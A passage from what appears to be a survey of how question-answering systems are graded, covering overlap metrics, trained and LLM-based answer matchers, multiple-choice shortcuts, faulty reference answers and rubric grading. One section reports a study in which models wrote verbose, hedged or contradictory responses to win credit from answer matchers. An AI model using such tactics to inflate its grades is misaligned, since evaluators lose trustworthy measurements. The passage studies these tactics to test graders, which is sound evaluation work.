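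BEM did much worse on a different kind of question. In *CFMatch* (2024), Li, Mondal and colleagues labelled 1,688 answers to questions about cause and effect, such as whether a glacier will have more or less blue ice than a frozen lake. BEM disagreed with the human labels on 702 of them, or 42%. It accepted "less" for "more" and "Thursday" for "Wednesday". F1 handles such one-word answers well because two different words score 0. It disagreed with the human labels on only 51 answers at a threshold of 0.5, but on 303 at 0.3 and 100 at 0.7. An evaluator without human labels would not know which threshold to use.

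Li and colleagues' own matcher, CFMatch, uses logistic regression, a much simpler method than BERT. Its inputs are the words of the question and both answers, along with the F1, precision and recall between the two answers. Li and colleagues trained it on Bulian and colleagues' examples and new ones based on the rules of quiz competitions, then tested it on 371 difficult responses from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, many of which the show's judges had first ruled on wrongly. CFMatch agreed with the final expert rulings 36% of the time, against 32% for exact match, which rejected every response. This is a weak result, because a program that accepted every response would have agreed with the experts 68% of the time.

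Trained matchers can also inflate scores. Li and colleagues trained a BERT matcher on Bulian and colleagues' data and used it to score the answers of LLaMA 2 7B, a small Meta model, on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The matcher accepted 83% of the answers, while exact match accepted 4%. The answers had no human labels, but 83% is almost certainly too high, because human graders gave the best system in Kamalloo and colleagues' study 75.8% on a sample of the same benchmark.

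### Long answers before 2025

The problems are worse when the answer is a paragraph. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that led the public ranking for ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. They then showed that ROUGE-L, the metric used to score the answers, was a poor measure of quality.

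| Text scored as the answer | ROUGE-L × 100 |
|---|---|
| A random answer from the training data | 16.2 |
| RAG, an earlier system | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Copying the question beat two real systems because the references often repeat words from the question. The new system also scored higher on ROUGE-L than the longest human answer, but when people compared the two, 68% preferred the human answer and 14% the system's. The ranking's combined score counted an answer's ROUGE-L only if the system's top search result was the right document, but this did not test whether the system had used that document. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the documents their system had retrieved with random ones, its ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2.

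Questions on ELI5, such as "What causes traffic?", often have many good answers that share few words, and a single reference covers only one of them. Collecting more references helps less than expected. ELI5 has about twelve human answers per question, and these still score low against each other, partly because Reddit users can read the existing answers and may try to add something different.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, asked experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose the better of two long answers, then tested how often automatic scores picked the same one. ROUGE picked it for 58% of the pairs and BERTScore for 57%, where guessing would give about 50%. Always picking the longer answer matched the experts' choice 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 80% of the time.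 Xu and colleagues also used older collections of human judgements. In one of these, people usually preferred the human answer to the model's, and ROUGE agreed with them 43% of the time, worse than guessing.

*LFQA-E* (2024) objects that this comparison may be unfair because it lacked reliable reference answers. This is reasonable, since a score based on a reference can't be better than the reference, and Xu and colleagues' references were Reddit posts. But it doesn't explain Krishna and colleagues' result with copied questions. Better references could reduce the problem of a score rewarding copied questions, but not remove it.

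### Measurements since 2025

Better references do help on some questions. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 2,079 long answers from seven language models, including GPT-3.5 and several Llama models. The raters saw a reference answer and judged correctness and informativeness. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the ratings, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

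| Questions | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o with detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval: factual, with closed answers | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| ASQA: factual but ambiguous | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE: open-ended, from Yahoo! Answers | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.85 |

On WikiEval, which has only 50 questions, the two older scores did slightly better than a language model judge. On the open-ended questions, they were useless or misleading. BERTScore's overall correlation was −0.24, but its correlations within each of the seven models ranged from −0.10 to 0.26. The negative overall figure is therefore probably due to models whose answers people liked more tending to get lower scores. This is a serious problem for anyone ranking models.

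Xian and colleagues also found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore fall as answers get longer, whereas Krishna and colleagues had found that cutting answers short lowered ROUGE-L. These results can both hold because a longer answer usually covers more of the reference's words, which raises recall, but a smaller share of its own words match, which lowers precision. An F-measure therefore tends to be highest when the answer is about as long as the reference, so whether writing more raises the score depends on the reference's length.

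Studies of legal texts report different results. *BenGER* (2026) compares automatic scores with blind human grades for 45 long solutions to German law problems, 30 written by people and 15 by language models. The correlation was 0.70 for BLEU and 0.68 for ROUGE, and nearly the same for the model-written solutions alone. These are the best results for overlap scores on long texts among these studies. But with only 15 model-written solutions, the true correlation for such texts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. On larger collections, where a language model judge replaced the human graders, the correlation for ROUGE on model-written solutions ranged from 0.25 to 0.69.

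*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports much lower figures for answers to legal questions. BLEU's correlation with human ratings of relevance was between 0.05 and 0.25, depending on the dataset and the length of the phrases counted, and BERTScore's was 0.17 on one dataset and 0.06 on the other. Part of the difference may come from how much the grades vary. *LeMAJ* warns that when most answers get full marks, a few changed scores can shift the correlation a lot. Solutions to law problems vary more in quality, and a more complete solution probably uses more of the expected legal terms. Overlap would then correlate with the grade without measuring whether the reasoning is right.

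Correlation with human ratings doesn't show whether a score is too generous. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) examines how well automatic scores measure whether a simplified legal sentence keeps its original meaning. BERTScore was higher than the human rating in 82% of cases. Overly generous scores are the worse error here because they let through sentences whose legal meaning has changed, while overly strict scores only reject some good simplifications.

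BERTScore's high values are also hard to interpret. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for continuing stories, 32 system configurations scored between 8.02 and 9.08 on a ten-point version of BERTScore, so even the worst had a score that sounds good. Language model judges gave the same configurations between 3.30 and 9.39. BERTScore still helped show which configurations were better, since its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the judges' ranking.

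*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that BERTScore agrees better with human judgments than BLEU and ROUGE do, especially on paraphrases. For question answering, the evidence is mixed. *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark for Arabic language models, supports the guide's claim, but BERTScore did no better than ROUGE-L on WikiEval and worse than F1 on Bulian and colleagues' short answers.

### Can cheap scores rank systems?

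Overlap scores are quick to compute and repeatable. Li and colleagues needed 2 seconds to compute F1 for 10,210 answers, 14 seconds for CFMatch, and 98 minutes for a BERT matcher on an ordinary processor (10 minutes on a graphics processor). F1, BLEU and ROUGE are as repeatable as exact match, and so is BERTScore if the embedding model stays the same. The usual defence of overlap scores cites both properties and adds that errors on single answers matter less when an evaluator averages over a whole benchmark.

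The claim about ranking has some support for short answers. In *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight models on questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, where most reference answers are short phrases, often names. The table shows rank correlations with human grading for whole systems and correlations with human verdicts for single answers.

| Score | Ranking systems | Judging single answers |
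|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.73 | not reported |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a grader, with the reference | 0.95 | 0.79 |

ROUGE-L is much better at ranking systems than at judging individual answers, as the defence predicts. But the test was easy, because it compared only a handful of models and the best was often 15 to 20 points ahead of the others. On questions about images, where all the models did badly, ROUGE-L's correlation for ranking systems was still 0.76, but BERTScore's fell to −0.27.

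In Kamalloo and colleagues' results, ten of the twelve systems search for documents and tend to answer in a few words. F1 puts 40 of the 45 pairs of these systems in the same order as the human graders and reverses three. The other two pairs are tied on one measure but not the other. But when the two versions of InstructGPT are included, the rank correlation between F1 and human grading is only 0.37. F1 places both below the other ten because they write longer answers, while human graders place one first and the other at least level with the fourth-best system. Word overlap can therefore badly misrank systems that answer in different styles, even if it ranks systems with similar styles well.

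More references make the scores more accurate if the question has a limited set of correct answers. On SQuAD, Bulian and colleagues compared F1 based on one reference with F1 based on all of them, about three per question. For each of three systems, the extra references raised F1 by about 7.5 points, to within 3 points of the human grade. BEM rose by about 4 points, so it depended less on extra references. Kamalloo and colleagues instead stored each reference as a pattern that matches many spellings, and tested this on 444 older quiz questions. The resulting ranking of systems matched the human graders' ranking, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but the scores were still about 10 points too low on average.

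ROUGE-L was unreliable on ELI5 even with about twelve reference answers per question. Adding references helps if they cover most of the correct answers, which is possible when a question asks for the name of a river but not when it asks what causes traffic.

Differences in style remain a problem for current evaluations because some models write much more than others. On *BALSAM*, SILMA-9B, whose answers were short, got higher ROUGE and BLEU scores than models that wrote more. Many references were also too short to share a run of three or four words with any response, so BLEU was zero even where single words and pairs matched. Agreement with human graders generally improved when a language model first extracted the answer from each response. But this extra step removes much of the cost advantage of these metrics, and the evaluator could instead ask the language model directly whether the response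 matches the reference.

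## Language models as answer matchers

Word overlap fails when two texts say the same thing in different words, or different things in nearly the same words. Current language models handle both cases much better, so many evaluators now ask a model whether the response gives the reference answer.

### The matcher's instructions

Chandak and colleagues give the matcher the question, the reference and the response, and instruct it to check only whether the two answers agree, not whether the response is true. A response matches if it has at least as much information as the reference, in any wording, so the more specific "Labrador" matches the reference "dog". The matcher can reason first but must end with 1 for a match or 0 for no match.

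These rules allow some false acceptances. If the question is what pet someone owned and the reference is "dog", the response "Labrador" matches even if the dog was a poodle. For numbers, the prompt allows a relative error below 1%, which covers rounding but is too loose for counts. If the reference is 365, the rule accepts 366 because the error is about 0.3%. It accepts off-by-one errors for every whole number from 100 upwards, whereas the cascade in Xin's audit began to do so at 10,000. A language model may apply the rule less mechanically than a program would, but that makes its verdicts harder to predict.

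A matcher that gives only 0 or 1 scores a response such as "I don't know" as 0, the same as a wrong answer, because it lacks the information in the reference. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, adds a third verdict, "not attempted". Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The first gets the remaining 60 wrong, while the second gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 40. With only two verdicts, both models score 40%. With the third, an evaluator can also report that the second model was right on 67% of the questions it attempted, against 40% for the first.

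Some evaluators use a language model only when a rule-based check does not confirm a match. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), which tests 39 models on quantum field theory, first compares each final answer with the reference symbolically. If that comparison fails or is inconclusive, Anthropic's Opus 5 compares the response with the reference and a worked solution. The second stage should correct many of the symbolic checker's false rejections, but a false acceptance at either stage stands because an answer needs to pass only one.

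### Why matching is usually easier than judging

A judge without a reference answer has to determine whether a response is right, which can be almost as hard as finding the answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. They showed models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. A model passed a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. The models did about as well on this task as on answering the questions without options, and the smaller models did worse. The test probably overstates how hard judging is, because a judge needs only one correct verdict per response.

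In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how a reference answer affects grading by language models. They collected 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, and at least two people labelled every response. Language models then graded the responses with and without the reference answer in the prompt.

| Grader | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without reference |
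|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-4B with the reference answer did much better than Qwen3-235B without it, although the larger model has almost 60 times as many parameters. A matcher still needs some ability of its own, because Llama-3.2-1B reached only 44% with the reference answer and did no worse without it.

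Matching loses its advantage when a task has many different correct answers, as in the earlier example of a graph with a cycle. Even when the task is simply to name an odd number, the response 9 is correct but does not match a reference answer of 7. Chandak and colleagues therefore do not recommend matching for translation, summarization, theorem proving or programming.

### How well matchers agree with better graders

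Chandak and colleagues first compared the methods on the hardest level of MATH, where the rule-based checker Math-Verify could supply the true grades. They graded Qwen2.5-7B's responses in several ways and measured how well each agreed with Math-Verify. MATH also has a multiple-choice version, so they could check whether the model picked the right option on questions it answered correctly in its own words.

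| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |

Choosing the option with the highest likelihood did worse still. In 85% of the disagreements for standard multiple choice, the model picked the right option for a question it could not answer without the options. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43. The two methods gave credit for different questions, and the differences nearly cancelled out in the total.

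The π values for matchers measure agreement with Math-Verify, which sometimes rejects correct answers. When a matcher accepts one of these answers, it is counted as the matcher's error. This can't matter much when π is already 0.97. A bigger limitation is that mathematical answers are short and fairly standardized, so this test is weak evidence of how well matchers handle ordinary language.

Chandak and colleagues therefore also graded answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond by hand. Two of them compared 800 MMLU-Pro responses and 792 GPQA-Diamond responses with the reference answers, using web search and calculators. The responses came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V3 and a recent Llama model, used as matchers, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Models that judged without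 a reference answer agreed less well with the human graders, and multiple-choice scoring agreed less well still. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, over 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct.

This design favours matchers when the reference is wrong, because the human graders also relied on it. A matcher that follows the wrong reference agrees with the graders, while a judge that grades the answer correctly is counted as wrong. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since judges also did much worse than matchers on MATH, and every model except the smallest was less accurate without the reference on Yan and colleagues' test.

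The results also apply only to questions that work without options. Many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following options is correct?", don't. DeepSeek-V3 rated the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro for whether a model could answer them without the options, and 5,500 passed. Chandak and colleagues drew 800 of these, and two annotators checked them and kept 493. The same check had left 126 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Together, the two filters would keep very roughly three in ten MMLU-Pro questions. The filtering sharply reduced the number of law, psychology and history questions, so the evidence for matching is strongest in science and mathematics.

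Switching from multiple choice to answer matching also changed the ranking of 17 models on the filtered questions. Models built for chat, such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Gemma-3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. The rankings differed slightly depending on whether DeepSeek-V3, Llama-4 Scout or Qwen3-4B was the matcher, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

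When the models had to write their own answers to GPQA-Diamond instead of choosing from options, accuracy dropped by more than 20% across the models, and the best one scored 60%. A benchmark that looks nearly solved in multiple-choice form can therefore still separate models when it is given without the options.

Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice in this comparison, even though it needs a second model. The tested models wrote longer responses when the prompt included options. They usually solved the problem first, and if their result was not among the options, they tried again or went through the options one by one. The matcher's short judgments cost less than this extra text.

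### What the options give away

Multiple choice can overstate ability because the options may reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions not used in training.

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% |
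| GoldenSwag (continuing a text) | 4 | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% |

One MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy. Nine of its ten options end in the unit J/K, and the correct one is just "0". When Gemma-3 27B had to answer without the options, it calculated 2.89 J/K, which is wrong. In another MMLU-Pro question, the correct option is much longer than the rest.

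Adding more options does not necessarily help. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, which lowered the accuracy of guessing from 25% to 10%. But the trained model's advantage over guessing rose from 14 points to 31, perhaps because options written by a language model differ in style from the original ones. Removing shortcuts is also difficult. GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of the older benchmark HellaSwag, was meant to reduce them, yet the trained model did better on it (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

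These figures show how much information the options contain, which may be more than an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B reached only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that sees the question may also solve it without using an available shortcut.

### Trained matchers and errors by answer type

As an alternative to general-purpose models, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters specifically to match answers. They collected responses from 19 models on 24 benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, and people checked all the test-set labels and the harder cases in the training set. To teach the matchers to ignore differences in form, Chen and colleagues also rewrote mathematical answers in equivalent ways, renumbered answer options and varied the sentence that states the final answer.

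On benchmarks left out of training, even the smallest xVerify model graded 95.5% of responses correctly, compared with 96.2% for GPT-4o. The versions with 3 billion parameters or more did about as well as GPT-4o or slightly better. Asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict raised the cost of grading one test set from $13.09 to $20.15, but did not improve its accuracy on the left-out benchmarks.

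xVerify-7B graded 94.9% of the mathematics responses in this set correctly, but its F1 was only 87.9%. Accuracy makes the matcher look better than it should because most of these responses were wrong, and rejecting a wrong response counts towards accuracy but not towards F1. F1 combines the share of accepted responses that were correct with the share of correct responses that were accepted.

Yan and colleagues tested the same family of matchers on their own human-labelled responses. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts for each type of answer.

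| Grader | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 14.4% | 24.4% | 45.0% | 48.4% | 33.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.0% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.4% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.2% | 9.8% | 3.2% | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| xVerify-8B | 6.2% | 10.4% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 20.4% | 25.6% | 11.2% | 12.8% | 17.5% |

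All the language models had more trouble with expressions than with numbers. Yan and colleagues found that matchers often reject an expression that is correct but not simplified, or a list of values in a different order from the reference. GPT-4o was wrong on 13% of answers with several values and on 22% of equations. A symbolic checker handles many of these cases well, which is a good reason to combine it with a language model. Math-Verify's high error rates on options and text are less informative, because Hugging Face designed it for mathematics.

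The smallest xVerify model's error rate rose from 4.5% on Chen and colleagues' data to 17.5% here, while GPT-4o's rose from 3.8% to 6.9%. The two tests contain different mixes of answers, but both models faced that change, so small trained matchers seem to depend more on the kinds of responses they saw in training. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on Chen and colleagues' data because it supplied the initial labels.

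In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) also argue for language model graders in mathematics. They show cases where the symbolic checkers of two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, fail on unusual notation or answer formats, and they report clear improvements with their own grader. Yan and colleagues found that Math-Verify made more than four times as many errors on expressions as gpt-oss-120b, which suggests that such failures can be common.

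Average accuracy doesn't show how well matchers handle disputed answers. Yan and colleagues built a harder test from 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. The best graders, gpt-oss-120b and a trained matcher called CompassVerifier-32B, were right on 87.9% of them. GPT-4o was right on 72.6%, hardly better than the 70.9% a program would get by rejecting every response. Math-Verify reached 76.0%, probably helped by its tendency to reject, since most of the responses were wrong. Qwen3-32B dropped to 71.8%, but it was one of the five models used to select the responses. At least two of those five misjudged each response, so their low scores partly reflect the selection.

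The type of matcher also affects whether it tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with the same name, used 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The responses came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and averaged more than 4,500 tokens. When the graders saw the whole response and had to give a verdict immediately, the xVerify models were right about 89% to 91% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, was right 84% of the time but accepted 94% of the correct responses, more than any xVerify model.

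The difference was greatest in mathematics, where the xVerify models accepted only 54% to 65% of the correct responses and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 92%. A model's mathematics score would therefore be far too low with xVerify and might be too high with Qwen2.5-7B. The xVerify result is hard to reconcile with the high accuracy Chen and colleagues report for mathematics, though the harder questions and longer responses may partly explain the discrepancy.

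Letting a general model reason before giving its verdict can remove much of this trade-off. With up to 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B was right 91.1% of the time and accepted 93.7% of the correct responses, so it was as accurate as the best xVerify model and less strict. With only eight tokens, it produced no valid verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B, however, became less accurate with the extra tokens. The token limit can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, and an evaluator who reports only the matcher's name leaves it out.

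### Verbose, hedged and contradictory responses

A model could try to please a matcher by writing a lot or by mentioning several answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, and their prompt may even invite it, since it lets a response include additional possible answers. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond normally and in three manipulated ways:

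- Verbose responses added length without changing the content.
- Hedged responses became vague and included several answers when the model was unsure.
- Contradictory responses gave the correct answer first and a conflicting answer later. To write these, the models saw the answer options.

Four matchers then graded all the responses, once with a yes/no verdict and once with a score between 0 and 1. In most comparisons, the manipulated responses scored lower than the normal ones. The result for contradictory responses is the most reassuring. These contained the correct answer by design, so a rule that only searches for the reference would have accepted them, but the matchers gave them less credit.

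The result for hedging is weaker evidence. In one example, the normal response states that the wavelengths of a lithium ion are one-ninth of hydrogen's. The hedged version says only that they are shorter by a factor "related to the square of the atomic number". Such a response may score lower because it omits the answer, so it doesn't test whether a matcher would accept a list of specific guesses.

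Hedging raised partial-credit scores much more often than it flipped yes/no verdicts. On GPQA-Diamond, it turned a rejection into an acceptance for 0% to 9% of the questions, depending on the matcher, the tested model and the type of question. It raised the partial-credit score for 13% to 49% of them. The comparison is not quite fair, because an increase of 0.1 counts as a success under partial credit, while a yes/no verdict has to flip. But the averages also give some cause for concern, because hedging slightly raised the average partial-credit score in seven of eight comparisons when Qwen2.5-7B wrote the responses, though it lowered the average in all eight when GPT-4.1 mini wrote them.

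In one case, the choice of matcher affected scores more than the manipulation did. Gemma-2-2B gave much higher scores than the other matchers on GPQA-Diamond and accepted every response in some subsets. Chandak and colleagues found that small Qwen3 models match answers well, but this evidently isn't true of every small model. An evaluator can easily detect such leniency by pairing responses with the wrong questions, as Gan and colleagues did in the SanSi experiment, and checking that the matcher rejects them.

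Attacks that search systematically for text that a particular grader will accept are a greater threat than these simple strategies.

Even without manipulation, a matcher can give the same response different grades on different runs. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) divides a grader's error into a systematic part, which is its average over many runs, and random variation around that average. Grading each response several times reduces the random variation but not the systematic error, such as a matcher's consistent rejection of unsimplified expressions.

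### Checks of matchers in current use

Several prominent benchmarks now depend on answer matching, including SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from many fields) and BrowseComp (questions about facts that are hard to find on the web). Evaluators also use it for older question sets that originally relied on exact match.

Recent checks of such graders are mostly encouraging. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 short answers from five datasets without seeing the labels from the matcher, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kappa was 0.97 between the matcher and one person, 0.93 between the matcher and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. The matcher agreed with them about as well on Gemini's answers as on GPT-4o's, so it showed no clear bias toward Gemini's.

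The two people agreed least on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, with a kappa of 0.85. The matcher agreed with one of them at 0.97. The study attributes the disagreements to ambiguous reference answers. That is plausible, but 80 answers per dataset are too few to rule out errors by the matcher or one of the people.

Questions about long conversations appear to be harder to grade. LongMemEval tests whether an assistant can use information from a user's earlier chats. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) compares automated grades with those of two people on about 100 randomly chosen answers. The grader agreed with the first person on 92.9% of the answers and with the second on 90.6%, and the two people agreed with each other on 92.7%. When answers likely to be difficult were added, agreement fell to 86.6% between the grader and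 the first person and to 85.8% between the two people. Because people disagree this often on these questions, a better matcher could not score much higher by this measure.

Matchers can also fail to find an answer in a long output. *Grading the Grader* (2026) examines a data-analysis system on 153 tasks that people had labelled after reading the full transcripts. None of the automated graders accepted a wrong answer, but the sample is small, so up to about 4% of acceptances could be wrong in general. The main problem was rejecting correct answers. In 94 cases, asking the system to restate its result produced an answer that was easier to grade. A lenient language model grader had found no match in 78 of the original outputs. Some of these outputs may not have contained a clearly stated number, so asking for a short final answer is better than relying on the matcher to find one.

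### Errors in the reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, even a perfect matcher rejects the correct answer and accepts responses that repeat the mistake. High agreement with human graders doesn't rule out such errors, because the graders in most of these studies also compared responses with the reference.

Errors in the reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the references are wrong, the matcher makes no mistakes, and no response happens to repeat a wrong reference. A model that is right on 60% of the questions scores 57%, and only about 7% of its rejected responses are correct. A model that is right on 98% scores about 93%, and about 71% of its rejected responses are correct, so its measured error rate mostly reflects faulty references.

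*HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, confirmed 668 as correct in their original form and revised another 1,143. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected benchmark. On questions where the original problem statement or reference answer was wrong, the average gain was 30 to 40 points. Not all of this gain comes from corrected reference answers, because a mistake in the question can also make it impossible to answer.

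In the audit, experts repaired the questions and language models checked them for consistency. The model checks could favour answers that models tend to give, so some of the gain might reflect agreement among models. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk. The models' confidence also tended to differ between faulty and sound questions, which suggests that it could help evaluators decide which references to check first.

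A simpler way to find wrong references is to look for questions that almost every model fails. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, people reviewed each multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found that the answer key was wrong for two of the 25 such questions in a high-school exam, and for none in two other exams. The remaining questions with very low accuracy were difficult, depended on images or referred to other questions in the exam.

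This procedure finds only errors that lower the models' scores. If the key is wrong and most models give the same wrong answer, the question looks easy and nobody reviews it. Correcting the key only where models fail can therefore make scores too high. A fairer audit also checks a random sample of the questions that models were marked correct on. A judge that isn't shown the reference answer can help choose more questions to review, because it doesn't assume the key is right.

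## Grading long answers by rubric, by claim and by proof

An answer matcher gives a single verdict, which suits a response that makes a single statement. A long response makes many. Suppose the question is "Why does ice float, and how does this help fish in a lake survive the winter?" and a model responds:

"Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water and floats. The ice then insulates the water below. The deepest water stays at 0 °C, because water is densest at that temperature."

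The last sentence of the response is false. Fresh water is densest at about 4 °C, so the deepest water usually stays a few degrees above freezing. A single accept-or-reject grade would either hide this error or ignore the two correct explanations. Another response might correctly explain the low density of ice by the open arrangement of molecules in its crystals, but it wouldn't match a reference that mentions only expansion.

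Evaluators therefore break the grading of a long answer into smaller judgments. In rubric grading, they list in advance what an answer should and shouldn't contain. In claim checking, they split the answer into statements and test each one.

### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric for the ice question might look like this.

| Criterion | Points | Met by the response? |
|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | +5 | yes |
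| Explains this by expansion or by the crystal structure | +3 | yes |
| Explains that ice insulates the water below | +2 | yes |
| Says that water is densest at 0 °C | −4 | yes |

The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive points:

(5 + 3 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.6.

Without the negative criterion, the response would get full marks. A response that says only "Ice is less dense than liquid water" scores 0.5, slightly less than the longer one. If the rubric deducted 6 points for the false statement instead of 4, the longer response would score 0.4 and rank below the shorter one. Choosing the weights therefore requires a judgment about how bad an error is, and experts can reasonably disagree about that.

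The best-known benchmark of this kind is HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied these rubrics to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The median summary was graded on 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid. A longer response has more chances to meet the positive criteria, so HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, lowers the scores of responses longer than 2,000 characters.

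### How well graders apply rubrics

Studies of HealthBench measure a grader's agreement with physicians by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses the same measure, explains that giving both verdicts equal weight makes macro-F1 less sensitive than raw agreement to an uneven mix of labels. A grader that marks every criterion as met can't score above 0.5.

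HealthBench's validation data contain 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 responses. GPT-4.1 originally reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* measured 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample of 3,000. Both scores are well below 1, but physicians also disagree with each other. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement in five of HealthBench's seven themes.

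In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians judged the same responses against 911 criteria in total and agreed on 75.6% of them (kappa 0.51). Their overall scores for a response differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1. A rubric score for one response is therefore a rough measurement even when a physician does the grading.

The HealthBench validation covers only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria were each specific to a single conversation, and the validation doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 applies those.

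Models tend to agree less with human graders when answers can receive partial credit. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B science questions, reference answers and grading guidelines, and had it grade students' short answers. With two labels, correct and incorrect, it agreed with the human labels on 76% of answers. With five labels, including "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant", it agreed on 57%. Some drop is expected with more labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The model was generally more lenient than the human graders and often labelled irrelevant answers "partially correct".

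Deng and colleagues also ran the grader ten times on each answer and kept only the verdicts on which enough runs agreed. With five labels, requiring more runs to agree cut the share of answers graded from 92.8% to 54% but raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 64.1%, so many of the errors were consistent across runs.

### What rubrics miss

A rubric penalizes only the errors its writer anticipated. If the response about ice had ended with "Ice conducts heat better than copper", no criterion in the table would apply, and the response would score 1.0.

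Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often this happens in medicine. They had another model insert one clinical error into each of o3's responses to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, leaving the rest unchanged. A grader then scored both versions against the benchmark's own rubric. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

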